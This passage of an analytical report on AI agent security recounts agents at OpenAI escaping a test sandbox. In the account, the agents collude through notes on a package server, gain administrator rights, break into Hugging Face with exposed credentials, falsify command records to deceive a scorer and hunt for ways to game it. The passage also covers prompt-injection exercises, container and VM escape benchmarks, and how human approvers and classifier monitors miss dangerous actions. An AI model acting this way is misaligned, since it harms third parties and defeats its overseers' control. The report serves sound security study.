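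The repair follows Hardy's reasoning closely. A new filter inside the virtual machine passes a request to Anthropic only if it carries the credential issued for that user's session, so the filter checks both where the request is going and whose rights it uses. Anthropic put the filter on the user's side because its servers couldn't distinguish a request from Cowork from any other customer's. According to the account, the allowlist filter Anthropic had built itself failed, while the virtual machine and other standard parts worked as intended.

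A better model might have recognised that the instructions in that file came from a stranger, but this would have made no difference in an exercise Anthropic ran in February 2026. A researcher on an internal security team emailed an employee what looked like an ordinary request from a colleague, with a prompt to paste into Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Most of the prompt read like routine setup work, but it also told Claude to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. The employee ran it. When Anthropic repeated the prompt 25 times, Claude sent the credentials 24 times.

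Anthropic's model-level defences rely on the user's intent, checking for signs that the agent is about to do something the user didn't ask for. Here the user, an employee who had been deceived, had typed the request, and Claude was not confused about whom it served. Asking the employee to approve the action might not have helped, since they had already chosen to run the prompt.

All 24 runs used the same prompt, so they show how consistently Claude responds to that prompt but provide little evidence of how often such tricks work in general. Anthropic's statement that there was "nothing anomalous" for a classifier to catch also seems a little strong. Sending stored credentials to an unfamiliar address is suspicious whoever asks for it, and a more careful model could stop and check. But programmers sometimes have good reasons to move credentials around, so a model that always refused would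 get in their way. Anthropic recommends two defences for this case, a network rule that blocks the address and a sandbox that keeps the credentials out of reach. Either works without anyone having to judge the request.

After the exercise, staff discussed the working prompt in Anthropic's chat system until someone pointed out that some of the company's internal agents read it. The team then added a marker to the thread so they would notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

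### When another program acts on the agent's output

The agent can also have fewer rights than the other program. In July 2026, The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* described Pillar Security's findings that trusted software outside four coding agents' sandboxes acted on files the agents had written.

In this direction the deputy is the outside software. It has the programmer's full rights and treats the project folder as the programmer's own work, although an agent now writes much of what is there. The agent only needs permission to write in its folder, which a coding agent must have to do its job. A stronger sandbox would not help, because the agent doesn't have to escape it. Someone has to change the outside software so that it stops trusting those files, or prevent the agent from writing files that other programs will act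 on. Claude Cowork, for example, can open a folder in read-only mode, but then it can't edit the documents there.

The deputy can also be another agent. *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (2026) describes systems in which one agent retrieves information, another analyses it and a third carries out actions. An attacker who gains control of the retrieving agent, which has few rights, can use it to pass along a forged instruction, and the acting agent may accept that instruction as legitimate. Anthropic sees a similar risk in its own designs. A helper agent can shield the main agent from a web page by reading it and returning only the facts. But if the main agent trusts the helper more than the page, it will give an instruction that gets past the helper more credence than if it had read the instruction on the page itself.

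The two directions can also occur in sequence. The Next Web reports that prompt injection was the trigger in Pillar's findings, so an outsider first used the agent, and the agent's files then caused a more privileged program to act. The more reliably a model resists injection, the more often it stops this sequence at the first step.

### How often do attacks succeed?

Agents have become much better at resisting attacks. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* cites an early benchmark of 1,054 test cases in which roughly one attack in four succeeded against an agent built on GPT-4. On the Agent Red Teaming benchmark from Gray Swan, a security company, Anthropic reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeed about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, and 5 to 6% when the attacker gets 100 attempts and can adapt between them.

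Claude models did so well on that benchmark that Anthropic stopped using it, according to the Japanese news aggregator TechFeed. Gray Swan, Anthropic and the British and American government AI institutes built a replacement with 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, all indirect, meaning that the planted instruction is in material the agent reads. The newer results below, after 15 attempts, come from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The older ones, from a Gray Swan test of "very strong" attacks, come from its *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The last column uses the previous section's formula for independent attempts.

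| Model | Test | One attempt | Repeated attempts | If attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan, very strong attacks | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Agent Red Teaming | about 0.1% | 5–6% after 100 | about 10% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Replacement benchmark | 0.5% | 5.5% after 15 | 7.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Replacement benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 | 3.0% |

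The tests differ, so only the last two rows can safely be compared with each other. In every row, repeated attempts succeed less often than they would if each attempt were independent. Rounding could explain this gap for Opus 4.7, but the other gaps are too large. Some scenarios probably resist nearly every attack, while others fail within the first few attempts. If so, an average rate can understate the risk to a company whose own use of the agent is among the more vulnerable ones.

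In September, after Opus 5, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model. The model's *System Card* (2026) describes it as the company's most robust so far on the replacement benchmark.

OpenAI's results also depend on how the attack arrives. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of attacks delivered directly through chat and 3.77% of those hidden in tools and outside content. The two rates are only roughly comparable because the attack sets differ, but the second is the relevant one for an agent that reads other people's documents.

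The tools that a deployer connects make an even larger difference. VentureBeat reports that all 200 attempts failed when Claude Opus 4.6 worked in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its screen, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded without additional safeguards, and the success rate reached 57.1% by the 200th attempt even with those safeguards. This supports IMDA's decision to treat access to outside systems as a factor in both likelihood and impact.

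More capable models are not always better at resisting attacks. Anthropic tested agents that use a web browser, with additional safeguards switched off. The attack success rate was 29.7% for Mythos 5, from the company's most capable class of models, but only 0.93% for Sonnet 5, from a less capable line. It was 31.5% for Opus 4.8 and 3.70% for its successor, Opus 5. Resistance seems to depend heavily on what developers train for, so a deployer who switches to a more capable model should check its resistance separately.

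The Decoder reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios when safeguards were on. That is an excellent result, but with a sample of that size, about 2% of similar scenarios could still be vulnerable. Attackers will also try things the testers did not. The security vendor PromptArmor, which has a commercial interest in the problem, states in *FrontierBreach* that its attacks work on leading models from every provider, including a version of Google's Gemini 4. According to The Decoder, OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

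### Fewer failures, with more at stake

Anthropic, like IMDA, separates the likelihood of a failure from its impact. Safeguards and training have steadily reduced the likelihood, while the possible damage grows as agents gain skills and access. Anthropic writes that a year earlier it would have refused outright to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, and that such access is now routine.

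A rough calculation shows how quickly new connections can use up the gains from a better model. Suppose strangers' text reaches an agent through *a* services, each of which brings *n* attacks a year, and each attack succeeds with a small probability *p*. Suppose also that the agent can reach *b* services worth attacking, and that a successful attack does damage *D* at every one of them. The expected damage per year is then

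*n* × *a* × *p* × *b* × *D*.

An email account counts towards both *a* and *b*, since strangers can write to it and it holds private messages. Many shared document stores and code repositories also count towards both. The expected damage grows with the square of *k*, the number of such services an agent is connected to. On the replacement benchmark, Opus 5 cut the attack success rate after 15 attempts from 5.5% to 2.0%, a factor of 2.75. Going from three such services to five multiplies the expected damage by 25/9, or about 2.8, which cancels that improvement.

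Real services are not equally valuable, and few attacks would reach all of them, so the square is closer to a worst case than a forecast. The formula is more useful for showing which connections are safe to add. Damage from this source requires an agent that both reads untrusted text and can reach something valuable. If an agent reads strangers' text but can reach nothing valuable, *b* is zero, and if it works only on trusted internal records, *a* is zero. In either case the expected damage is zero, however easy the model is to fool.

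David C passes on a rule with the same logic, from an online discussion between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. Under the rule, when a model processes text from some party, the model's rights should drop to that party's. An assistant that reads email from the public could then do only what a member of the public could do. The rule is attractively simple, but it would stop the assistant from doing many of the things people want it for, such as checking a customer's complaint against the company's private records.

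Deployers who want more than that have to accept some risk. David C advises them to gauge the worst case by asking what would happen if an attacker had direct access to every tool the model can use. He suggests that a system that couldn't tolerate this may not be a good use for a language model.

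## Do sandboxes hold a capable agent?

A sandbox is supposed to contain the damage when every other safeguard has failed, whether someone fools the model or the model makes a bad decision by itself. In 2026, two groups of researchers tested this by telling models to break out. In the same year, agents at OpenAI broke out of a sandbox although nobody had told them to.

### Containers

Many developers run agents in a container, a kind of sandbox that gives a program its own files and processes but shares the kernel (the core of the operating system) with the host, the machine it runs on. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) measures how well models can escape from containers. Its benchmark, SandboxEscapeBench, has 18 tasks. In each task, an agent works in a container with a planted weakness, and a file on the host holds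 a short secret text, called a flag, that the agent can read only by escaping. The agent knows that escaping is the goal, but not what the weakness is. The host is itself a virtual machine, so an agent that escapes the container is still confined.

Some of the weaknesses are configuration mistakes that developers make in practice, and others are known flaws in outdated software. An expert rated each task from 1 to 5 by how long it would take a security professional, with levels 1 and 2 taking less than half an hour. Each model got five attempts per task, with up to 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) per attempt.

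| Model | Successful attempts, all tasks |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 49% |
| GPT-5.2 | 27% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 16% |

GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 did well on the easy tasks and succeeded in 40% of attempts at level 3, but never solved a task at level 4 or 5.

Each tenfold increase in the token budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. Marchand and colleagues therefore warn that a model that fails at one budget may still succeed at a larger one. Many attempts cost around a dollar. The token budget also limits how long an agent can keep working, so it is partly an autonomy setting. The same model in the same container is more likely to escape if it can run for longer.

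GPT-5.2 did much worse than the older GPT-5. Marchand and colleagues suggest that newer training may have weakened its skills as an agent, but some of the gap may exist because GPT-5.2 was less inclined to try. In their transcripts, it stopped before its budget ran out in 92% of its failures, and about 46% of its attempts contained language that resembled a refusal. Claude Opus 4.5 never stopped early. A low score on this test therefore doesn't prove that a model is unable to escape.

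Within two months of publication, the researchers updated the paper with results from newer models, which they gave 100 million tokens per attempt. One of them, Claude Mythos Preview, solved every task at least once in five attempts. It failed in 14 attempts, and in all 14 the sandbox had stopped responding. The benchmark counts a crash as a failure because in a real deployment it would attract attention and end the agent's work, although it could still harm the company running the server. If the model made the full 90 attempts, its success rate was about 84%. The token budget was 40 times larger than before, so the improvement isn't all due to the model.

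These results show that a container offers little protection if it is badly set up or out of date. Such mistakes are easy to make. While building the benchmark, the researchers learned that models had found four escape routes the researchers hadn't intended, some of which used default login details on the outer virtual machine. Marchand and colleagues advise developers to treat ordinary container isolation as insufficient by default. The results don't measure how often an agent would escape from a well-maintained container, since every task contains a known weakness and nobody is watching for attacks.

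### Virtual machines

A virtual machine is the usual next step up, because it has its own kernel. Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026) describes a test of one by a security company with early access to GPT 5.6-Cyber, an OpenAI model with strong hacking skills. The tester, whom SC Media identifies as Artem Dinaburg, told the agent that it was in a hacking contest and had to break out of a virtual machine and read a file on the host, a Linux computer that Dinaburg used for software development.

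After about an hour, the host froze. The agent had written its own attack on a flaw made public a few weeks earlier. Dinaburg had no doubt that the attack would have worked after some revision and scored it as a success, although the agent hadn't read the file. Dinaburg then installed the latest updates for that version of Linux. The agent still got through by combining two flaws whose fixes hadn't reached that version.

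For the third round, Dinaburg rebuilt the virtual machine software from its newest source code and left out every feature the test didn't need. The agent worked for about 12 hours, during which Dinaburg mainly restarted the computer when it froze. The agent abandoned several unsuccessful approaches before escaping through four flaws, three of them previously unknown.

Missing updates could explain the first two rounds, but the third is harder to explain that way because no fix existed. A virtual machine that would have confined a weaker model failed to confine this one, so it lacked what the first section called independence of enforcement.

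*Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, by the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026), introduces a quotation from the test with "It won't work", which is a broader claim than the evidence supports. Dinaburg also ran the agent against Firecracker, a virtual machine system that its designers kept small to give attackers little to exploit. The agent crashed the host again but didn't escape. Trail of Bits thinks it might have succeeded with more time, but calls Firecracker "obviously a substantially harder target". This fits Miller and Shapiro's advice to keep the trusted parts small. A typical virtual machine relies on a lot of shared software for networking, displays and storage, and a flaw in any of it may let an agent escape.

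The test also used only one tester's computer, which was an easier target than some. It ran an older version of Linux with certain processor protections switched off, and the agent could download source code and research papers. Even the third escape relied partly on a flaw already fixed in newer versions of Linux, so a fully updated computer would have stopped that attack, though the agent might have found another. The agent also started on the host and logged in to the virtual machine from there, so it could have cheated, although Dinaburg could check the final attack for this.

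### The controls at OpenAI

In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August. On the same day, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published its own findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, wrote it.

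The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each task gives an agent a program with a specified flaw, and the agent has to use that flaw to retrieve a flag. OpenAI had set the agents' capability, autonomy and access at very different levels.

**Capability** was high. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is also available to the public. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking because it wanted to measure the most the models could do. The public versions have stronger safeguards, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026).

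**Autonomy** was also high. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in parallel, and many ran for days. Neither a person nor a reviewing model approved their steps.

**Access** was supposed to be low. The agents had no direct connection to the internet and were meant to have no contact with one another. They could install software from an internal package server, which fetched packages from the internet and kept copies.

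Separate controls are supposed to make this arrangement possible, with tight limits on access compensating for high capability and autonomy. The package server was the weak point, and agents had been finding uses for it since spring.

### From a note to the internet

On May 8, during a training run, an agent received a spreadsheet task that depended on online documents. The agent had no internet access, so OpenAI had unintentionally made the task impossible. The agent kept looking for a solution and tried to make the package server fetch the documents. This failed, but the agent discovered that it could write files to the server. The incident shows that an agent's autonomy can't be assumed to stop at its access limits, since an agent without the access its task requires does not necessarily give up.

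Four days later, another agent needed a file that was missing from its task. It thought an agent elsewhere might have the file, so it left a note on the package server asking for it. Other agents found the note and began to leave their own. OpenAI had given all the agents the same credential for the server, which let them write as well as read, so they didn't need to exploit a flaw. Each agent had its own sandbox, but they could all leave messages on the server, like the drop box in Snyder's example, so they were isolated only as long as none of them thought to do so.

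By May 26 agents had used the package server to reach the internet, partly by using information from the notes. The sandbox still blocked direct connections, but the server could connect to the internet and now did so on the agents' behalf, which made it a confused deputy. OpenAI had restricted what the agents could do directly and assumed this would also restrict what they could do through the server.

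On June 26, agents exploited a previously unknown flaw to turn their ordinary credential into administrator rights over the server. In Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman's terms, a right had leaked. The agents' activity eventually overloaded the server, which went down on July 4. OpenAI investigated, took the server offline and switched to a rebuilt one. The company also removed the shared credential from new runs, blocked the flaw and reported it to the server's developer. Cybersecurity tests resumed on July 7.

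By July 8 agents were back on the internet and had found another way to leave each other notes. On July 9 two of them gained full control of the virtual machines around their containers. One then tried to connect to the internet directly. OpenAI's network controls blocked the connection, so the agent went through the package server.

Deleting the old notes did not return OpenAI to its position in April. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that training of the persistent research model began on June 11, when agents could already use the server in these ways. OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for going outside their intended limits, and that this behaviour became more common during one of the training runs behind this model. Correcting an access setting doesn't remove what a model learned while the setting was wrong.

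### Into Hugging Face

Agents guessed that Hugging Face might hold material related to their tests. On July 10, one of them found 14 working credentials belonging to Hugging Face users publicly visible online and shared them with the others.

OpenAI had never given its agents those credentials. Deployers usually think of an agent's access as the accounts and keys they have issued, but an agent on the open internet can also use whatever other people have left exposed. Agents in unrelated training runs had already used exposed Hugging Face credentials in May.

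On July 11 agents used the credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's systems, first to obtain confidential information and then to run their own commands. In less than 13 hours they went from running commands in one place to administrator-level control of several groups of machines. By July 13, when Hugging Face shut them out, they had run code on 41 of its production data-processing systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

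METR counted roughly 1,200 agents on the main message board between July 8 and 13. Together they posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents took part in the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% soon joined in. Most of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI launched never used the board.

A rough calculation shows why contact between agents mattered so much. Suppose each of 1,200 agents has a 1-in-1,000 chance of finding a way out by itself. If they are isolated from each other, there is a 70% chance that at least one escapes, but on average only 1.2 do. If the first agent to succeed can tell the rest, the chance of a first escape is still 70%, but all 1,200 can then use the same way out, so the average rises to about 840. Isolating agents from each other can therefore reduce how many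 escape, even though it doesn't prevent the first escape.

The probabilities in this calculation are invented. The calculation also leaves out some of the board's effect, because the agents did things together that METR believes none could have done alone. Some volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances of passing the test. A company that measured only a single agent's skill would have underestimated what the group could do.

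### What the agents were after

The agents were trying to pass the test, but OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents were also more likely to use the board when they had harder tasks and more tokens to reason with. As in the container tests, a larger budget gave an agent that kept trying more opportunity to find a way around its limits.

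Within hours of setting up the main board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flags without solving their tasks. But after reading the paper that introduced ExploitGym, they expected the scorer to examine a record of their work and reject flags obtained this way. So they broke into Hugging Face, mainly to look for clues about how the scorer worked.

The agents attacked another company to get around this check, but according to METR, OpenAI's version of the test didn't have it. They could have submitted the flags and passed.

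METR used an AI model to classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The model labeled 97 as interested in the scorer, including around 60 for whom this was the main motive. For roughly 30, the main motive was to find solutions or records of other agents' attempts. The investigators didn't have time to check the labels carefully, and the two motives are hard to separate because a record of another agent's attempt could also reveal how the scorer worked.

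The agents generally recognised that Hugging Face was off limits. One noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, but continued: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few held back. One agent decided the activity was malicious and refused to take part. Another kept using stolen access but would not restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. When an agent asked the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset, a second agent objected and the first dropped the idea. These are individual cases that METR came across, and it concludes that ethical concerns rarely changed what agents did.

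No agent warned a human. METR's search found between three and six that considered it, and some of those decided that reporting wasn't their task or saw no easy way to do it. OpenAI had let the agents install software but apparently hadn't given them an obvious way to report a broken task.

The behaviour depended heavily on the set-up. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, using the instructions and software from its commercial coding product cut the rate of such break-ins more than a hundredfold.

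### The warnings

OpenAI was in roughly the position of the observer in Feng and colleagues' scheme, and it had several chances to press the off-switch.

Around May 26 an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed forbidden internet access. On June 27 a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity in the research environment. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the package server as a message board and as a route into the network. On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

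The investigation after the July 4 outage found that someone or something had gained administrator control of the server. OpenAI fixed the immediate problem, but the leaders responsible for incident response didn't learn of the message board or realise its significance. The Stack also cites a *Financial Times* report that people had warned OpenAI its training approach could lead to an incident like this.

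OpenAI didn't discover its part in the attack until Hugging Face had already dealt with it. Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on July 16, and the next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its data was affected. On July 19 an alarm led OpenAI to its own agents, which had by then also taken administrator control of part of the company's research infrastructure and read 956 stored secrets, such as keys and passwords. The next day OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials it had found among the agents' files. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled two of them because of the break-in, and OpenAI realised that the two companies were probably investigating the same event.

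High autonomy is easier to justify if people will step in when something looks wrong. In this case the monitoring often worked, but the people who saw the warnings didn't know how serious they were or didn't pass on what they knew. OpenAI says its current system, in which AI monitors read agents' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That may well be true, but the run continued even after an alarm reached the right people on June 27.

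### How far to trust the accounts

METR's team spent six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits. OpenAI limited the investigation to seven questions and to the period from June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the records METR read date from July 7 or later. The investigation did not cover the first notes in May, the attack on OpenAI's own systems or the quality of OpenAI's response. METR couldn't run the research model behind most of the activity. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published findings, although METR writes that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions.

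Critics objected that an investigation on these terms isn't independent, because OpenAI decided what the team could examine and publish, and METR needs the goodwill of AI companies to investigate future incidents. METR took no payment and stands by its conclusions, but it admits that concern about discouraging companies from inviting investigators affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions. In OpenAI's favour, the company invited the team back twice and supplied a much larger set of transcripts for the third visit, and the published account is unflattering.

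The records are also hard to check. The team had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and had to leave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and in one case failed to make clear that an agent's behaviour was malicious and deceptive. Some agents had also learned to falsify the record of their own commands to try to deceive the scorer, which METR found in at least 96 transcripts. All the cases it identified were small, obvious tests, but METR can't rule out subtler ones.

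The investigation's most reliable finding is probably the size of the incident. The team traced 99 of 100 random messages from the board to agents in its transcripts, so it can't have missed many participants. Its findings about motives are less certain because they depend more on the AI model's judgement. The investigation provides almost no evidence about whether similar things happened elsewhere at OpenAI, because METR wasn't allowed to look.

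### Was it just bad security?

Several commentators think the incident reveals more about OpenAI than about AI agents. The computer scientist Cal Newport argues that there was no "rogue" agent, because ExploitGym systems exist to get round restrictions and break into servers. He thinks the real problem was OpenAI's sloppiness. Jason Keirstead, a security executive who spoke to The Stack, called the agents' access to the package server "entirely unnecessary". In *The OpenAI “rogue AI” that wasn’t*, ndurner reports Dr. Khlaaf's similar view that words like "rogue" obscure faulty incentives and a sandbox with a path to the network.

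Timnit Gebru, who directs the Distributed AI Research Institute, called OpenAI's announcement "a masterclass in branding and marketing" that played down how serious the incident was (Combs, 2026, *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*).

Much of this is right. Sharing one credential among thousands of agents and letting a run continue after tracing an alarm to it were basic security mistakes, and avoiding them did not require a new theory of AI.

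Newport's argument does not fit the agents' instructions, however. They were told to attack a particular program through a particular flaw. They used the skills the test was meant to measure, but against Hugging Face, which was not their assigned target and which many of them wrote was out of scope. Live Science treats the incident as evidence of both considerable autonomy and failed security, which seems fairer.

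Whether a sandbox is adequate also depends on the model inside it, not only on the quality of its security. OpenAI writes that it had balanced security against usefulness based on its understanding of the threat at the time. In July it repaired the server and blocked the flaw its agents had used, but agents were back on the internet within about two days. In Dinaburg's case, too, each repair was reasonable, but the agent got past it.

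The critics' case is strongest as practical advice. A server with no internet connection can't fetch anything from the internet, however capable the agent using it. OpenAI could have copied the packages its tests needed onto an isolated server beforehand, and it has since removed the package server from this environment. Copying packages in advance suits a test, where the organisers can decide what the agents will need. It works much less well for a coding agent whose job includes finding packages that nobody thought to provide.

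## Does human approval keep autonomy where it was set?

Nobody approved the individual steps of the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. Most coding products let programmers require their approval for each step, which is what a low autonomy setting usually means. But the setting only controls when the agent has to stop and ask, not how much thought the programmer gives to the answer. Autonomy in practice, meaning how far the agent acts without a person really deciding anything, can therefore exceed the nominal autonomy that the setting allows. A programmer who clicks "approve" on everything without reading it is nominally an approver, in Feng and colleagues' terms, but in practice is closer to an observer.

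### What a 97% approval rate shows

According to Anthropic, Claude Code users approved about 93% of its permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) puts the figure at 97%. The company blames approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention to each prompt as they see more of them.

Reviewers may be approving requests without checking them, but we can't tell from a high approval rate alone. Most of a coding agent's requests are harmless, so a careful reviewer would approve most of them too. Suppose 30 of an agent's 1,000 requests should be refused. A perfect reviewer would refuse those 30 and approve the other 97%. A reviewer who refused 30 requests at random would have the same approval rate, but would let through about 29 of the 30 bad ones.

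Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, compared with 3% of individual requests, and suggests that people scrutinise plans more. The same objection applies, since people often reject a plan because they prefer a different design, while few have preferences about routine requests such as listing a directory.

Anthropic tested how carefully people review permission prompts by giving them a request known to be bad. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, it changed the text of one permission prompt to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts, which would be expected if people were getting tired of the prompts.

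This is much better evidence than the approval rate, though Anthropic ran the study and used it to justify a change to its product. The testers were in a test environment, and people may check requests more carefully when their own projects are affected. But even if programmers at work caught three times as many such commands, they would still miss most of them.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, found a much higher blocking rate among people from outside the software industry. They supervised a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of those seven. This was an easier test of attention, because the prompts were few and plainly worded, and bad requests were common. Participants may also have approved some of the extra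 actions because they liked them. About 88% let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21% let it announce publicly that the user was travelling.

Another group in Yan's experiment set rules in advance for four kinds of action, such as spending money. Given the options "allow", "ask" and "never", they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When those rules required their approval for the overreaching actions, they approved two-thirds. This group blocked less overreach than the people who were asked about every action, yet participants in every group reported feeling highly in control.

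Programmers' own accounts also suggest that many don't read the prompts closely. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Reading the code doesn't make up for this, since a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the code. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) asked 107 practitioners how they handle permission requests. About 48% said they read them carefully, 21% said they approve by default, and a third said they had become less careful over time. Neither sample is representative, and people probably overstate their care.

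Approval prompts sometimes don't show users what they are authorising. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents harming users' files, and finds that failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains, which the user doesn't see.

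### How people supervise agents in practice

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) is the largest published study of how much autonomy people give their agents. It covers millions of interactions from Claude Code and from the service other companies use to build their own agents on Claude.

New users of Claude Code turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn runs from when Claude starts working to when it stops.) Anthropic attributes this to people moving from approving each step to watching the work and intervening when something goes wrong.

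This is plausible, but interruptions are weak evidence that anyone is catching dangerous actions. People interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and next most often because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Someone who is only watching also has to notice a deletion and react before the command runs, whereas refusing approval prevents it. The comparison also can't show that experience changes people, since those who stay for 750 sessions may have been more trusting from the start.

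The typical turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. This growth was smooth across model releases, whereas better models alone should have produced a jump with each release. Anthropic suggests that growing trust, more ambitious tasks and changes to the product also contributed. Autonomy in practice can therefore rise while the model and the approval setting stay the same.

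The agent's behaviour also affects its autonomy. Claude stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic describes autonomy as "co-constructed" by the model, the user and the product, so a deployer who changes the model may also change how often the agent asks for clarification.

Anthropic had Claude classify 998,481 actions by other companies' agents. Claude labeled 73% of them as involving a person in some way, which is an upper bound because it sometimes labeled actions this way when no person was involved. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for the most complex, such as searching for unknown security flaws. People were therefore less often involved in the work that is probably hardest to check. The data come from one developer, and Anthropic could not see whether a person reviewed the results later.

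In a follow-up, Anthropic studied about 400,000 Claude Code sessions up to April 2026 to see whether people without coding experience can direct an agent through complex technical work. If they can, more approvals will come from people who can't read the commands they are approving.

Anthropic advises governments not to require human approval of every action, because this would slow people down without necessarily making agents safer. The company sells agents and would benefit if governments followed this advice, but the experiment with planted commands supports it. The experiment suggests that legally required approval could catch only one dangerous command in seven.

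### When a model does the approving

Developers have responded by giving much of the approval work to another model. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one such system. The agent can read files and edit the current project without review. A language model, called the classifier, decides whether to allow or block most other actions, such as running commands and fetching web pages. It first makes a quick decision that errs towards blocking, then reasons more carefully about anything it flagged. If it blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code asks the user.

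The main target is overeager behaviour, where the agent tries to help but goes further than the user authorised. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked Claude to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work in a code repository), and Claude tried to delete branches on the shared server.

In Anthropic's tests, the classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. It missed 17% of real overeager actions, so Anthropic says auto mode catches about 83% of them. But the test included only 52 overeager actions, so the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 10% and 30%.

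If the classifier catches 83% of overeager actions and its misses are independent, the chance that it catches ten in a row is 0.83^10, or about 16%. The chance that at least one of the ten gets through is therefore about 84%. It would be 65% with a miss rate of 10%, and 97% with a miss rate of 30%.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system that OpenAI has for Codex. The table shows the same calculation for each published catch rate. The tests differ, and only the first two rows use the same commands.

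| Reviewer | Test | Share stopped | Chance that at least one of ten gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid testers | One planted dangerous command each | 13.6% | almost 100% |
| Claude Code classifier, August 2026 | The same commands | 89% | 69% |
| Claude Code classifier, earlier version | 52 real overeager actions | 83% | 84% |
| Codex Auto-review | Synthetic overeager actions | 90.3% | 64% |
| Non-developers in Yan's study | Seven actions beyond the task | 59.6% | 99% |

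Misses are probably not independent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. If a user's vague instruction causes one miss, it may well cause the same miss on the next nine similar actions. In the extreme case, where the classifier either catches all ten or misses all ten, the chance that at least one gets through is only 17%. The average is 1.7 misses per ten actions whether or not misses are independent, but in the extreme case any user who is affected gets all ten.

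*Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) proposes reducing such errors by stating clearly what the user has authorised. It tests the automated checkers in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code on tasks such as cancelling jobs and restarting services.

Ten overeager actions may also take a long time to accumulate. Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and needed no approval. The reviewing model checked the other 720 and denied seven. Codex found a safer alternative for four of those and stopped to ask the user about three. A person would therefore have seen three requests instead of 720. If all seven denials were correct and the reviewer caught 90.3% of bad actions, it missed fewer than one among the 10,000. At the same rate, a company whose agents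 take a million actions could expect about 75 misses.

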